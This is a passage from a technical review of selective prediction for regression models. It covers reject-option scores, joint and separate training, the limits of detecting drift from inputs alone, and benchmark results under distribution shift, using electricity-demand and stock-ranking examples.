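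Here S is the sum of squared training residuals, X is the matrix of training inputs and x is a row of inputs. Statisticians call the last factor leverage, and it grows as x moves away from the centre of the training data. For a line fitted to 100 days with a mean temperature of 5 °C and a standard deviation of 5 °C, the leverage is 0.01 at 5 °C and 0.10 at −10 °C, so the bound is about 3.2 times as wide at −10 °C.

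The outcomes affect this bound only through S, which is the same for every x. The ranking therefore depends on the inputs alone and cannot identify days with noisy demand.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove a lower bound on coverage:

φ(g) ≥ 1 − θ · √((s² − 1)(R(h_best) + s · R̂(h)))

where θ measures how quickly disagreement spreads across inputs as models move away from h_best. As the training set grows, s approaches 1 and so does the guaranteed coverage. In experiments with only 30 training cases, their score gave a lower risk–coverage curve than distance to the nearest training case on four of the five datasets that they plot, and did about equally well on the fifth.

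The guarantee compares h with the best model in the class, which may itself be poor. If demand rises in both cold and hot weather, all good straight lines can agree at 15 °C and still be wrong there. The method needs the same-distribution assumption for the factor s, which links errors on the training data to expected errors under P. The bound on |h_best(x) − h(x)| holds at any x, wherever it comes from, but h_best is the best model for P and may not be the best for the new data.

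### Refusing on expected regret

Leverage also appears in the epistemic reject option of Franc and Paplham, the rule that refuses when expected regret exceeds a set penalty, written δ here. Since the best predictor is unknown, the method averages over a posterior distribution, which weights each possible relation between x and y by how plausible it is given a prior and the training data. Under squared loss, the expected loss of a prediction is then

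T(x) = A(x) + E(x)

where A(x) is the expected noise variance and E(x), the expected regret, is the posterior variance of the mean outcome. The model refuses when E(x) > δ, whereas a model that uses total error refuses when T(x) > c. In linear regression with constant noise and a vague prior, E(x) is the noise variance times the leverage, so it ranks inputs exactly as El-Yaniv and Wiener's bound does.

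For example, demand might vary a lot on mild working days, and the training data contain 90 of them. Demand would vary little on a 41 °C day, but the training data contain no similar days. If the prior variance of the mean is 4 for each kind of day and the model learns about each separately, then E = 1/(1/4 + n/A), where n is the number of similar days in the training data.

| Day | Similar days | A | E | T | Refuse if T > 6? | Refuse if E > 2? |
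|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild working day | 90 | 9 | 0.1 | 9.1 | yes | no |
| 41 °C day | 0 | 1 | 4.0 | 5.0 | no | yes |

The two rules make opposite decisions on both days. Which is better depends on what a refusal costs. Suppose a refused day goes to an expert who knows the mean demand exactly but cannot predict the noise, and whose time costs δ. The refusal then costs A(x) + δ, so the ordinary rule refuses when T(x) > A(x) + δ, which is the same as E(x) > δ. If the refusal cost is flat, such as the price of a fixed amount of reserve power, T remains the right quantity to use. The regret rule also helps decide where to collect data, since data from more 41 °C days would make the model more accurate on such days, while data from more mild working days would barely help.

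In Franc and Paplham's simulation, the two rules performed almost identically with small training sets, because E made up most of T. Their performance diverged as the training set grew and E shrank.

E(x) does not depend on how common x is, so it stays valid under covariate shift if the prior and the family of possible relations are right. The method still assumes that the relation itself stays fixed. After heat pumps add 5 MW to demand on every cold day, the posterior is still concentrated on the old relation, so E stays small and the model keeps predicting.

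A user may want to limit both selective risk and average regret. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, prove that the highest coverage then comes from a threshold on a weighted sum of the true components:

(1 − λ) · A(x) + λ · E(x), with λ between 1/2 and 1

Setting λ = 1/2 ranks inputs by total error, and λ = 1 ranks them by regret. E(x) is the trained model's actual regret, including any bias.

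They also built a regression problem with one input to show how much the choice of goal matters. In one region the true curve oscillates fast with little noise, another region has little training data, and a third has a lot of noise. With the score that best reduces total error, the model refuses inputs in the noisy region. With the score that best reduces regret, it refuses inputs where the fitted curve is wrong, and with the best detector of unfamiliar inputs, it refuses those in the region with little training data.

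For now, the regret rule is easier to justify in theory than to apply to a large neural network, because the model has to estimate A and E separately and current methods do this poorly. Paplhám and colleagues tested fourteen methods on image datasets in which several people had labelled each image, treating the spread of the labels as the true distribution. Most of the tasks were classification, but one was estimating the age of a face. On most datasets, total error and regret ranked the images in nearly the same order, so it hardly mattered which one a model used. The rankings clearly differed on two classification datasets. On those two, for the median method, the best weighted sum of the two estimates came only 4% and 9% closer to the optimum than the better estimate alone.

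### Training both parts together

The methods so far train h as if it had to answer every input. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, argue that a model that may skip some inputs should specialize, like a student who has to answer only five of ten exam questions and studies the five easiest topics. SelectiveNet is a neural network with three outputs on top of shared layers. They are a prediction, a selection score between 0 and 1, and an auxiliary prediction that serves only for training. For a target coverage κ, the training loss is

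½ · [selective risk + λ · max(0, κ − coverage)²] + ½ · [average loss of the auxiliary prediction]

The penalty is zero if coverage reaches the target. With λ = 32, a shortfall of 0.1 adds 0.32 to the first bracket. The auxiliary prediction makes the shared layers learn from every training case. Geifman and El-Yaniv found that without it, the network concentrates on part of the data before it has learned useful features, and tends to overfit to the wrong part.

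The penalty only roughly controls coverage on new data. On an image-classification task, a 75% target produced 80% coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore reset the threshold on unlabelled inputs after training, much as in the plug-in method. With 1,000 such inputs, their bound puts coverage within 4.3 percentage points of the target with 95% confidence, but only if those inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the model is used on.

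Cheng and colleagues train both parts for a fixed refusal cost instead. A yes-or-no decision gives the training algorithm no gradient to follow, so they replace it with a smooth function. In one version, a network outputs a number p(x) between 0 and 1, and the loss for each case is

p(x) · (y − h(x))² + c · (1 − p(x))

This is the expected loss if the model answers with probability p(x). Minimizing it raises p(x) where the squared error tends to be below c and lowers it where the squared error tends to be above c.

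At the start of training, however, h usually predicts poorly on all inputs. If its errors all exceed c, p falls towards zero on every input. The error term then has almost no weight, so h stops improving and the model ends up refusing everything. Cheng and colleagues avoid this by training h alone at first. On a dataset of face photographs, for example, they do so for the first 40 of 100 rounds.

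The results depended on c, the penalty for each refusal. On medical images scored for the share of tumour cells, with errors multiplied by 1,000, never refusing gave an average loss of 16.8. With c = 15, the trained model refused about half of the images and had an average loss of 11.1, well below the 15 from refusing them all. The gain was much smaller in estimating ages from the photographs, where at c = 60 the model refused 95% of them and had an average loss of 59.8, just under the 60 from refusing them all.

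Cheng and colleagues also compared their method with SelectiveNet and a plug-in method at similar refusal rates on four tabular datasets. Their method had the lowest selective risk in 14 of 17 settings, but in nearly all of them its lead was smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

### When h can ignore the refusals

Even with a good start, joint training can get stuck. In the earlier example, the model refuses the very cold days at c = 4 because its expected loss on them is 5, although noise accounts for only 1 of that. Once the model refuses those days, they have no influence on h. Changing only g would raise the overall loss on those days from 4 to 5, and changing only h would make no difference. Changing both would lower it to 1, but an algorithm that adjusts one part at a time will never make both changes together. Li and colleagues prove that training can get stuck in this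 way whenever the noise variance is below c at some inputs and above it at others, even if h and g can be any functions.

They recommend "no-rejection learning", which means training h on all the data with ordinary squared loss and fitting g afterwards. This loses nothing if the model class contains the regression function h\*, a condition they call weak realizability. Since h\* has the lowest expected loss at every input, it is the best choice whichever inputs g decides to answer. For a trained h and an error estimate v, they also show that

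excess cost ≤ E[(h(X) − h\*(X))²] + E[|v(X) − r(X)|]

This bound holds even without weak realizability, but if the class is too simple, the first term stays large however much data the modeller collects.

Suppose demand is exactly 50 + |T − 15| MW, where the temperature T is spread evenly between −5 and 35 °C, and h has to be a straight line. The best line for all the data is flat at 60 MW. With c = 4, it is worth using only where it misses by less than 2 MW, which is on a fifth of days, and the average loss is about 3.5. A line fitted only to days below 15 °C predicts those days perfectly, and refusing the rest gives an average loss of 2. Training on all the data does worse because one line has to fit both cold and hot days, even though the model could refuse one of the groups. A V-shaped model wouldn't have this problem, since it could predict every day perfectly.

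Li and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a classifier, adapting an example by Bansal and colleagues. The most accurate straight boundary classifies 24 of 35 points correctly, and the system has to pass 20 points to a human to get 34 right. Another straight boundary classifies only 21 correctly, but the system needs to pass on only 15. A curved boundary that fits the data removes this conflict between the classifier's own accuracy and the number of points passed on. Li and colleagues also point out that Cheng and colleagues' proofs that joint training recovers the ideal h and g need the same condition on the model class, which the theorems don't state. The condition is needed because the best line for a given g cannot equal h\* if no line does.

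Li and colleagues used neural networks that could refuse 30% of inputs to compare joint and separate training. The table shows selective risk. In the first column, SelectiveNet trains only on the cases it accepts. The second column adds the auxiliary prediction, which they regard as halfway to no-rejection learning. In the last two columns, they trained h on all the data and then fitted either SelectiveNet's selection output or a linear estimate of the error.

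| Dataset | SelectiveNet, accepted cases only | SelectiveNet with auxiliary prediction | Separate, selection output | Separate, error estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 66.0 | 45.2 | 35.9 | 33.4 |
| Airfoil | 4.98 | 4.85 | 6.12 | 6.55 |
| Parkinson's | 11.7 | 12.1 | 13.6 | 6.94 |
| Energy | 1.54 | 1.19 | 1.42 | 1.25 |

Separate training did best on two datasets and joint training on the other two. Actual refusal rates ranged from 26% to 33%, so small differences in the results mean little. Li and colleagues conclude that SelectiveNet's success comes from its architecture, not from joint training. The concrete and Parkinson's results support this, but the airfoil results do not.

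Joint training depends more on the same-distribution assumption than separate training does, because g also determines which part of P the predictor learns. The line fitted to cold days predicts 30 MW at 35 °C, when true demand is 70 MW. This error does no harm if g refuses every hot day. But if g accepts a 35 °C day, the forecast is off by 40 MW, whereas the flat line would have been off by 10 MW.

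## Can a model tell from its inputs alone that its predictions have gone bad?

After training, every score described so far is a fixed function of the input, which is why the heat pumps did not affect the scores in the winter example. Pooling scores over many days might reveal a change, through a rise in the average score or a drop in coverage, but only if the distribution of the inputs has also changed.

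### The limit

Suppose a fixed model gives each input x a score v(x), and a monitor looks at the scores of N inputs, X = (X₁, …, X_N). It may use their mean, their spread or any other summary, and it raises an alarm when the result crosses some limit. The argument has three steps:

1. Whether the alarm goes off depends only on X, so there is a set A of input batches that set it off.
2. The probability of an alarm is P(X ∈ A) before the change and Q(X ∈ A) after it.
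3. If only the relation between input and outcome has changed, X has the same joint distribution under P and Q, so the two probabilities are equal.

A monitor that flags 90% of such changes therefore also falsely flags 90% of unchanged periods. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of changed periods it flags and the share of unchanged periods it does not flag, is exactly 1/2, as is its AUROC.

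If the inputs do change, the limit depends on how much. The total-variation distance between the two input distributions is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of batches:

δ = max over A of |Q(X ∈ A) − P(X ∈ A)|

The monitor's hit rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most δ, so

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ · (1 + δ)

Sanderink (2026) proves this bound for error estimates pooled over a group of stocks in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*. The bound also applies to monitors that track the scores over time and monitors that measure disagreement between several fixed models.

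Large batches can reveal small changes in the inputs. Suppose winters become 0.5 °C warmer and daily temperatures are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 °C. Then δ is 0.04 for one day and 0.68 for 400 days, and the best balanced accuracy an alarm can achieve rises from 0.52 to 0.84. But the alarm would show only that winters are warmer, and the forecasts might still be as accurate as before.

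The proof holds only if the joint distribution of the inputs stays the same. In a crisis, each stock's inputs may look much as before while the stocks move together more, and a monitor could detect that from the spread of the scores. Many forecasting models also use past outcomes as inputs. If yesterday's peak is an input to today's forecast, heat pumps change the inputs from the second day on, and the proof no longer rules out detection.

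The core result is not new, as Sanderink acknowledges. A 2014 survey by Gama and colleagues distinguished real drift, which generally can't be detected without outcomes, from virtual drift, which shows in the inputs. In 2020, Hinder and colleagues showed that detecting drift without outcomes amounts to testing whether the data are independent of time, and that under broad conditions there are detectors that work for every such change. In 2023 they showed that no universal detector of real drift can rely on the model's losses alone.

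A change in the demand model's loss is not a reliable sign that the relation between weather and demand has changed. A harsh winter doubled the model's average squared error without changing that relation. If forecasts that were 2 MW too high become 2 MW too low, the relation has changed but the squared error has not. This second limit matters less for a model that can refuse, because the right decision depends on the expected loss, regardless of why it rose.

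### When the inputs change and the errors do not

A monitor can also raise an alarm when nothing is wrong with the predictions. Suppose a demand model has an expected squared error of 1 at every temperature from −10 to 35 °C, and a mild winter keeps nearly every day between 8 and 12 °C. A test that compares this winter's temperatures with last winter's will soon detect the change. If c = 4 and the system refuses to predict while the alarm lasts, its expected loss is 4 a day instead of 1.

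*Detecting Concept Drift With Neural Network Model Uncertainty* (Baier, Schlör and colleagues, 2021) describes another source of false alarms. If a neural network gives almost no weight to one of its inputs, a change in that input can set off a test on the raw data without affecting any prediction. The user then pays for unnecessary labels and retraining.

Baier and colleagues monitor the network's uncertainty. For regression, they run each input through the network 100 times, randomly switching off different units each time, and take the variance of the 100 predictions. A change detector called ADWIN then compares the average variance in two parts of a recent window and raises an alarm if they differ by more than a set amount. They obtain labels and retrain the network only after an alarm. They report that this did better than competing methods on two synthetic and ten real datasets, covering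 both regression and classification.

This avoids alarms about inputs that the network ignores, but not all needless alarms. The detector responds to any difference in average uncertainty, so a mild winter could set it off by making the network more certain. The method also cannot detect a change in the relation between the inputs and the target if the inputs stay the same. Baier and colleagues acknowledge this but assume that such changes rarely happen in practice without some change in the inputs.

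### Corrupted and relabelled images

Sanderink illustrated the two cases with an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A second model learned to estimate the classifier's loss on each image, much as in the plug-in method. The test images came in 95 batches of 10,000, one for each combination of 19 kinds of corruption and five levels of severity. A batch counted as broken if the classifier's average loss on it was more than twice its loss on clean images, which was true of 78 batches.

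The average error estimate identified the broken batches with an AUROC of 0.955. A simpler measure of how unusual the images were did slightly better, at 0.961, so estimating errors had no advantage if the goal was only to spot bad batches.

For the other case, Sanderink kept the same 10,000 clean images and shuffled their labels in 95 ways. The average loss ranged from 0.46 to 16.26, but every image kept its score, so the AUROC was exactly 0.500. Seven other methods that use no labels, including average confidence and disagreement between two classifiers, had AUROCs of at least 0.998 for detecting low accuracy on the corrupted images, but they also fell to 0.500 here.

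As Sanderink notes, the score was bound to be 0.500 because the calculation doesn't use the labels. Random relabelling is also far more drastic than most real drift. The stock data give some evidence on the separate question of how often real changes leave the inputs unchanged.

### A panel of stocks

*When Alpha Breaks* (Sanderink, 2026) describes a model that ranks up to 100 AI-related US stocks. Gradient-boosted trees predict each stock's return over the next 20 trading days, relative to an index fund. The simulation runs from February 2016 to February 2025 and refits the model every month on earlier data. Each day's score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual returns, which is zero for a useless ranking and negative for a reversed one. The score averaged 0.072 up to the end of 2023 and 0.010 afterwards.

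A second model estimates how far each stock will end up from its predicted rank. Across stocks on the same day, these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.19 with the actual errors, so they gave some information about which stocks to avoid but almost none about which days to avoid. When the ranking model predicted poorly in 2024, the average estimate of excess error was 0.259, slightly below the 0.271 of other periods.

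Sanderink compared the average error estimate with an index built mainly from past rank correlations, with more weight on recent ones. The headline AUROCs, about 0.55 for the average estimate and 0.72 for the index, come from different tests. The 0.55 comes from testing whether a monitor identifies days whose new predictions will turn out badly. The 0.72 comes from a test that uses the results of predictions made 20 trading days earlier, which have just become known.

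| Monitor | AUROC for predictions made that day | AUROC for predictions made 20 trading days earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Average error estimate | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Index of realized outcomes | 0.52 | 0.72 |

The index is largely an average of the same results it has to classify in the last column, and results on neighbouring days have a correlation of about 0.87. Sanderink therefore calls the 0.72 a "persistence measurement". It shows that the index follows the model's recent record, while the error estimates do not. The middle column is the relevant one for deciding whether to trust today's predictions, and neither monitor does much better than chance there.

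Unchanged inputs are only one possible reason for the poor result of the pooled estimates. If N scores have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean is

σ² · [1/N + (1 − 1/N) · ρ]

For 10,000 independent images, the mean has a standard deviation of 0.01σ. For 100 stocks with ρ = 0.3, it is 0.55σ, and adding more stocks would barely lower it. That much noise could hide a real change in the average. Sanderink's experiments do not separate the two explanations. Doing so would require a test on small batches of independent inputs.

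The stock data bear on the assumption that relations rarely change unless the inputs change too. Sanderink identified 39 occasions when the model's results dropped and stayed low for at least three days. Before 23 of them, a measure of drift in the inputs and scores was no higher than usual. The measure may have missed other changes in the inputs, so 23 is probably an upper estimate. Even so, it suggests that a monitor without outcome data would have given little warning of many of these failures.

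Sanderink also tried a rule that stops trading when the VIX, an index of expected market volatility, is high compared with the past year. In three of eight selected periods, it stopped trading even though the model was working well. This may not be a good example of wasted refusals, because the underlying figures look doubtful. They put the VIX in the 97th percentile on average in the first half of 2023, when it was mostly lower than in 2022.

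### Detecting failure and gaining from it

Sanderink's system stops trading when the index falls below a threshold. Sanderink reports that the system refused to trade on 1,047 of 2,218 days (47%). Judged by the lagged results, 80% of the days on which it traded were good, compared with 66% of all days. But 527 of the refused days, slightly more than half, were also good.

The table shows how this affected a simulated portfolio that buys the ten highest-ranked stocks and bets against the ten lowest. The Sharpe ratio is the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns, so a higher value means more return for the same risk.

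| Policy | Sharpe ratio, whole period | Largest loss, March–July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Always trade | 2.73 | 7.4% |
| Refuse on flagged days | 1.93 | 7.4% |
| Always trade, less weight on volatile stocks | 2.61 | 8.8% |
| The same, with refusals | 1.89 | 8.4% |
| The same, with refusals and smaller positions in the most uncertain stocks | 1.88 | 6.7% |

Refusing lowered the Sharpe ratio in both comparisons and barely reduced the crisis losses. Most of the improvement from 8.8% to 6.7% came from shrinking positions in individual stocks, which the error estimates are better suited to. *When Alpha Breaks* also gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.88 for the last policy, but its table lists 1.88. The lower figure would make refusing look even worse.

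A refused month earns nothing, so refusing in months that earn nothing on average would have raised the Sharpe ratio. The ratio fell to 1.93, so the refused months must have been profitable on average. By the break-even rule, the system gave up more by refusing than it saved. Refusing at random in 47% of months would have given a ratio of about 1.7. The system did slightly better, but with only 90 months of returns the difference could be chance.

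This is partly because the index measures the ranking of all the stocks, while the profit comes from the twenty at the extremes. In 2024 the ranking was poor but the portfolio's returns stayed high. A selection function that predicts one kind of loss can predict another poorly.

Sanderink keeps the refusals despite their cost, because they are based on the model's actual record and because the money could go to another strategy in the meantime. In principle, a refusal does cost less if there is a good alternative, but the simulation assumed that the money earns nothing, so it doesn't show how much an alternative would help.

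All these results come from a historical simulation on one set of stocks. Sanderink chose the list of AI-related companies knowing which ones later did well, which may have inflated the portfolio's returns. If so, it also exaggerated the returns lost with each refusal. The crisis losses are based on only three monthly returns. The results show that detecting failure doesn't always help, but they are too narrow to show that it usually doesn't help.

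### Using outcomes as they arrive

Outcome data can expose a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes even if the inputs look the same, because the change alters their joint distribution. *Measuring the Discrepancy between Conditional Distributions* (Yu, Shaker and colleagues, 2020) proposes a test for this. The test measures how much two samples differ in inputs and outcomes together, and subtracts how much they differ in inputs alone. It then mixes the samples, splits them at random many times and checks whether the original difference is unusually large compared with those from the random splits.

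In all 100 runs of one simulation with 30 inputs, the test distinguished two relations that differed only in the shape of the noise. An older method did so in 67 runs. However, each sample had 500 cases, and a town has one demand peak a day, so 500 new cases would take about 16 months to collect.

A running total of recent losses can react sooner. The CUSUM method, which Sanderink applies to rank correlations, adds up how much worse than usual each result is. For squared error it would be

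C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + loss_t − usual loss − slack)

and the alarm goes off when C_t passes a limit. The slack keeps ordinary fluctuations from adding up. In the winter example, the average loss on the answered days rose from 4.5 to 37 after the heat pumps arrived. With a slack of 5 and a limit of 60, a loss of 37 every day would raise the total by 27.5 a day and set off the alarm on the third day.

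Smaller or noisier changes take much longer. To detect a drop of Δ in a daily result with variance s², the number of days needed is roughly

n = z² · (s²/Δ²) · (1 + φ)/(1 − φ)

where z sets how certain the alarm must be and φ is the correlation between one day's result and the next. Halving the drop makes the wait four times as long. For the stock model, Sanderink estimates that detecting a drop of 0.028 in the rank correlation would take 722 trading days, nearly three years. Within 30 days, only a drop of about 0.137 would stand out, enough to turn the model's usual skill into a reversed ranking.

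Waiting for the outcomes adds to this. In Sanderink's account, the rank correlation was already −0.112 in March 2024, but the index still looked normal because the results of the latest predictions were not yet known. The system therefore traded through the March losses. Its trading signal fell below the threshold in April and was close to zero by May. If a failure is short, a system like this may refuse only after the losses have occurred and then miss the recovery.

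The same thing happened on a smaller scale in live monitoring in April 2026, after a US tariff announcement. Sanderink reports a rank correlation of −0.604 for the first week, while the trading signal was 0.330. The signal later fell to 0.247 but never reached the refusal threshold of 0.2. By then, a separate rule based partly on drift in the inputs had cut most of the positions.

Partial outcomes can shorten the wait. Five days into the 20-day prediction period, the returns so far give some indication of whether the ranking is working. Sanderink applied CUSUM to these five-day results. It identified periods of poor performance with an AUROC of 0.796, compared with 0.714 for the average of full results, and had a similar rate of false alarms.

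The five-day results had the largest advantage over the full results for failures that the inputs gave no warning of. At equal false-alarm rates, the five-day results revealed 10 of 21 such failures before 2024, and the full results revealed 5. When both revealed a failure, the five-day results typically did so 25 trading days earlier. This early check isn't possible when an outcome arrives all at once, because there are no partial results to use.

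## How well do refusal scores work on real data that has shifted?

A score may identify which individual predictions to refuse even if it can't be used to detect when the model as a whole has become unreliable. In most tests of this after a shift, researchers train a model and a score on one dataset, then test both on another without updating either.

### Cell counts and heart volumes

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, trained neural networks to predict a number from a small image, using two synthetic and six real datasets. For one real dataset, they trained the networks to estimate the area of buildings in aerial photographs of two American cities, then tested them on photographs of rural Austria.

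Each prediction came with a 90% interval. Gustafsson and colleagues adjusted the intervals so that exactly 90% contained the outcome on held-out data, then measured the share that did so on the test images (the hit rate). Without refusals, no method's hit rate reached 90% on any of the six real datasets.

They then let the networks refuse, using four scores:

- the variance of the outcome, as predicted by the network
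- the variance of the predictions of five networks
- the average distance from an image to its ten nearest training images
- how thinly the training images are spread around an image, according to a simple density model

The last two scores compare images by the 512 features the network computes before predicting. Gustafsson and colleagues set the threshold so that the networks would refuse 5% of held-out images.

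The density score gave the best hit rates, but its success varied greatly between datasets:

| Task | Training images | Test images | Hit rate without refusals | Coverage | Hit rate, answered | Hit rate, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count cells (synthetic) | 50 to 150 cells | 1 to 200 cells | 54% | 0.54 | 89% | 13% |
| Measure a heart chamber (real) | contracted hearts | relaxed hearts | 73% | 0.71 | 75% | 68% |

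The last column, the overall hit rate, is a weighted average of the rates on answered and refused images. For the hearts, 0.71 × 75% + 0.29 × 68% gives 73%. The 29% of heart images that the network refused were unusual, but their intervals were nearly as good as the rest, so being unusual had little to do with whether an interval failed.

The gains were also small on the other real datasets. Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that a simple density model may not describe real images well enough, but they leave the question open. The kind of shift may also matter. Many of the synthetic test images have cell counts within the training range, so the network can safely predict on those and refuse the rest. All of the heart test images come from a phase of the heartbeat that was absent from the training data, so there may be no images on which the network can safely predict.

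The study's hit rates are only indirect evidence about selective risk, because a wide interval can contain the outcome even if the prediction is far off. Averaged over all the datasets, scores with higher hit rates also always refused a larger share of the images, so part of the density score's lead may come from refusing more.

### Engineering data

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* extends the evidence to tables of measurements by testing 12 methods on seven datasets. Under its "soft" shift, the test data are skewed towards one end of a variable's range but still overlap with the training data. Under its "hard" shift, the test data come from conditions with little or no training data. For example, a model of a power plant's output is trained on the coolest 75% of hours and tested on the hottest 25%.

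Under hard shift, the 95% intervals from the 11 methods that always answer contained the true value only 40% to 75% of the time on average, depending on the method. A selective predictor can still work if its intervals are widest where its errors are largest. The median rank correlation between interval width and actual error across datasets was 0.65 for ensembles of five neural networks, but only 0.22 to 0.23 for two methods based on decision trees and about zero for intervals of constant width.

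The ensembles ranked their errors fairly well but underestimated their size, with a hit rate of only 60%. The ranking can help a user who refuses the 20% of cases with the widest intervals. But because the estimated errors are too small, comparing them with a refusal cost c would lead a user to answer too often.

The trees failed because they treat every input beyond the training range like the nearest one inside it. In one dataset, the test buildings had more glazing than any in the training data. A forest of trees predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh/m², the value it had learned for the most glazed training buildings, while the actual average was 25.4. The interval widths also came from those training buildings, so they did not reflect the extra error.

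The twelfth method, weighted conformal prediction, can refuse. Unlike ordinary conformal methods, it gives more weight to held-out cases that resemble the data in use, based on an estimated density ratio. The new input also gets a weight, and if that weight exceeds 5% of the total, no finite interval can qualify as a 95% interval, so the method refuses. The table shows its results under hard shift, along with the growth in root mean squared error (RMSE) for the median of the other methods.

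| Dataset | New conditions | Growth in RMSE | Refused | Hit rate, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | hotter hours | 1.4 times | 95% | 93% |
| Jet engines | a new kind of fault | 1.4 times | 37% | 97% |
| Air-quality sensor | its first winter | 2 times | 68% | 95% |
| Concrete | older samples | 3.6 times | 97% | 67% |
| Building energy | more glazing | 5.6 times | 100% | – |
| Ship turbines | higher speeds | 14 times | 100% | – |
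| Yachts | higher speeds | 70 times | 100% | – |

Refusing every yacht looks sensible. But for the power plant, the mean squared error only about doubled, and the method still refused 95% of hours. By the break-even rule, refusing those hours is worse than answering if c is well above twice the old mean squared error. The benchmark calls refusal appropriate whenever inputs lie outside the training range, because no finite interval is guaranteed there. That is right for a user who needs the guarantee, but the unguaranteed predictions may be better for someone who wants the lowest average loss, counting c for each refusal.

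Many refusals also reflect a shortage of held-out cases, not difficult inputs. If a few cases carry most of the weight, the interval rests on little evidence. The effective sample size measures this:

ESS = (Σ wⱼ)² / Σ wⱼ²

The effective sample size (ESS) equals the number of held-out cases if all weights are equal and approaches 1 if one case dominates. Under soft shift, the method refused to predict for 76% of yachts, where the ESS was 7, and 54% of buildings, where it was 12. It refused at most 1% of cases on the four datasets with an ESS above 120. Even without shift, it refused 31% of yachts. Better density ratios would not fix the high refusal rates. On the six datasets where the exact ratios were known, using them raised the average refusal rate from 26% to 28%.

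### When a stricter threshold lowers the risk

The heart image results show that a model can refuse many inputs and improve little. Refusing can also make its predictions worse overall, and a short calculation shows when this happens.

Let R(t) be the selective risk and φ(t) the coverage if the model answers every input whose reliability estimate is at most t. Lowering the threshold from t₂ to t₁ makes the model refuse one more slice of inputs, those with estimates between t₁ and t₂. Let L be the average loss on that slice. The inputs answered before the change are the slice plus those the model still answers, so the old risk is a weighted average:

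R(t₂) = a · R(t₁) + (1 − a) · L, where a = φ(t₁)/φ(t₂)

Rearranging gives the change in risk:

R(t₁) − R(t₂) = (1 − a) · (R(t₁) − L)

The risk therefore rises if L < R(t₁) and otherwise falls or stays the same. A stricter threshold never raises selective risk if and only if every slice has an average loss at least as high as that of the inputs that remain. Day 7 of the winter example violates this condition.

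This is Doku's condition of no inversion zones, with loss in place of accuracy. Doku applies it to regression using RMSE, which gives the same condition because taking the square root doesn't change which of two risks is larger.

Doku also gives a stricter condition that implies this one, namely that the expected loss never falls as the reliability estimate rises. The difference matters under covariate shift. Suppose three groups of inputs, from most to least trusted, have expected losses of 1, 4 and 3. The stricter condition fails because the loss falls from 4 to 3 between the last two groups.

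| Share of each group | Risk, all answered | Risk, third group refused | Risk, second and third refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2.67 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| Use: 10%, 45%, 45% | 3.25 | 3.45 | 1.00 |

Each refusal lowers the risk in the training data, but refusing the third group raises it in use, even though no input has become harder to predict. This could not have happened if the groups had been in the right order, however their shares changed. Doku recommends checking for such reversals on held-out data before using a refusal score, but a score can pass that check and still fail on a different mix of inputs.

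### Film ratings

Doku's main test of the condition uses MovieLens, a collection of film ratings from one to five stars. The model predicts a rating from patterns shared across users and films. One version of the test removes all past ratings for some users, and another does the same for some films. The third is the split by date mentioned earlier, with later ratings as the test data. The reliability score is the number of past ratings available for the user or film, and in the split by date it is the lower of the two counts. The table shows the RMSE in stars.

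| Share refused | New users | New films | Later ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.057 | 1.068 | 1.027 |
| 5% | 1.034 | 1.067 | 1.023 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.063 | 1.021 |
| 15% | 1.021 | 1.063 | 1.028 |
| 20% | 1.015 | 1.062 | 1.034 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.062 | 1.035 |

For new users, the error fell at every step. For new films, it fell at every step except the last, where it rose by 0.0001, but refusing a quarter of the predictions lowered it by only 0.006 stars. The error can therefore fall steadily even when refusing has almost no benefit.

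For later ratings, refusing a few predictions helped, but refusing more than 10% made things worse. Doku attributes this to counts capturing structural uncertainty, which comes from missing data, but not contextual uncertainty, which comes from changing tastes.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Doku also reports steady gains for a classifier that assigns hospital stays to care pathways, whose accuracy rose from 35% to 99% as coverage fell to 0.9%. That test involved no deliberate shift. Doku relies mainly on the steady gains to infer that structural uncertainty dominates there, so the result isn't independent evidence that structural uncertainty leads to steady gains.

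Other scores did better on the later ratings:

| Score | RMSE, none refused | 10% refused | 25% refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.027 | 1.026 | 1.028 |
| Number of past ratings | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.035 |
| Recency of past ratings | 1.027 | 1.017 | 1.018 |
| Predicted chance of a large error | 1.027 | 1.022 | 1.016 |
| Disagreement among five models | 1.024 | 1.008 | 1.001 |

Disagreement was the best score, but using it to refuse a quarter of the predictions lowered the error by only about 2%. Combining recency with counts did worse than using either alone. When a logistic regression combined them, the error rose to 1.043 with 25% of predictions refused. Doku found that in another combined model, the counts outweighed the recency information.

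The fourth score comes from a classifier that learns which predictions have large errors. Doku advises against relying on such classifiers, because the AUROC of one fell from 0.71 on the training data to 0.62 on later ratings. Yet a similar classifier produced the second-lowest error in the table, so a score can lose much of its accuracy after a shift and still be better than some alternatives.

Doku also tried recalibrating the counts on recent ratings. The test ratings formed four consecutive blocks, and each block used the one before it for recalibration. With 15% of predictions refused, the average error was 1.032 with recalibration and 1.028 without. The whole difference comes from the first block, which had no earlier block to recalibrate on. In the other three, recalibration barely changed the average error.

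Changing the threshold does not change the order in which a model refuses inputs. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) similarly argues that calibration alone cannot correct a classifier's bad ranking, so closing the gap to a perfect ranking requires a score that orders the inputs better.

### Learning which forecasts are hard

One way to get a better ranking is to learn from many time series at once. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* does this with monthly and quarterly data from three public collections:

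1. At many past dates in each series, make a forecast for the next six months or four quarters and measure its error as a percentage.
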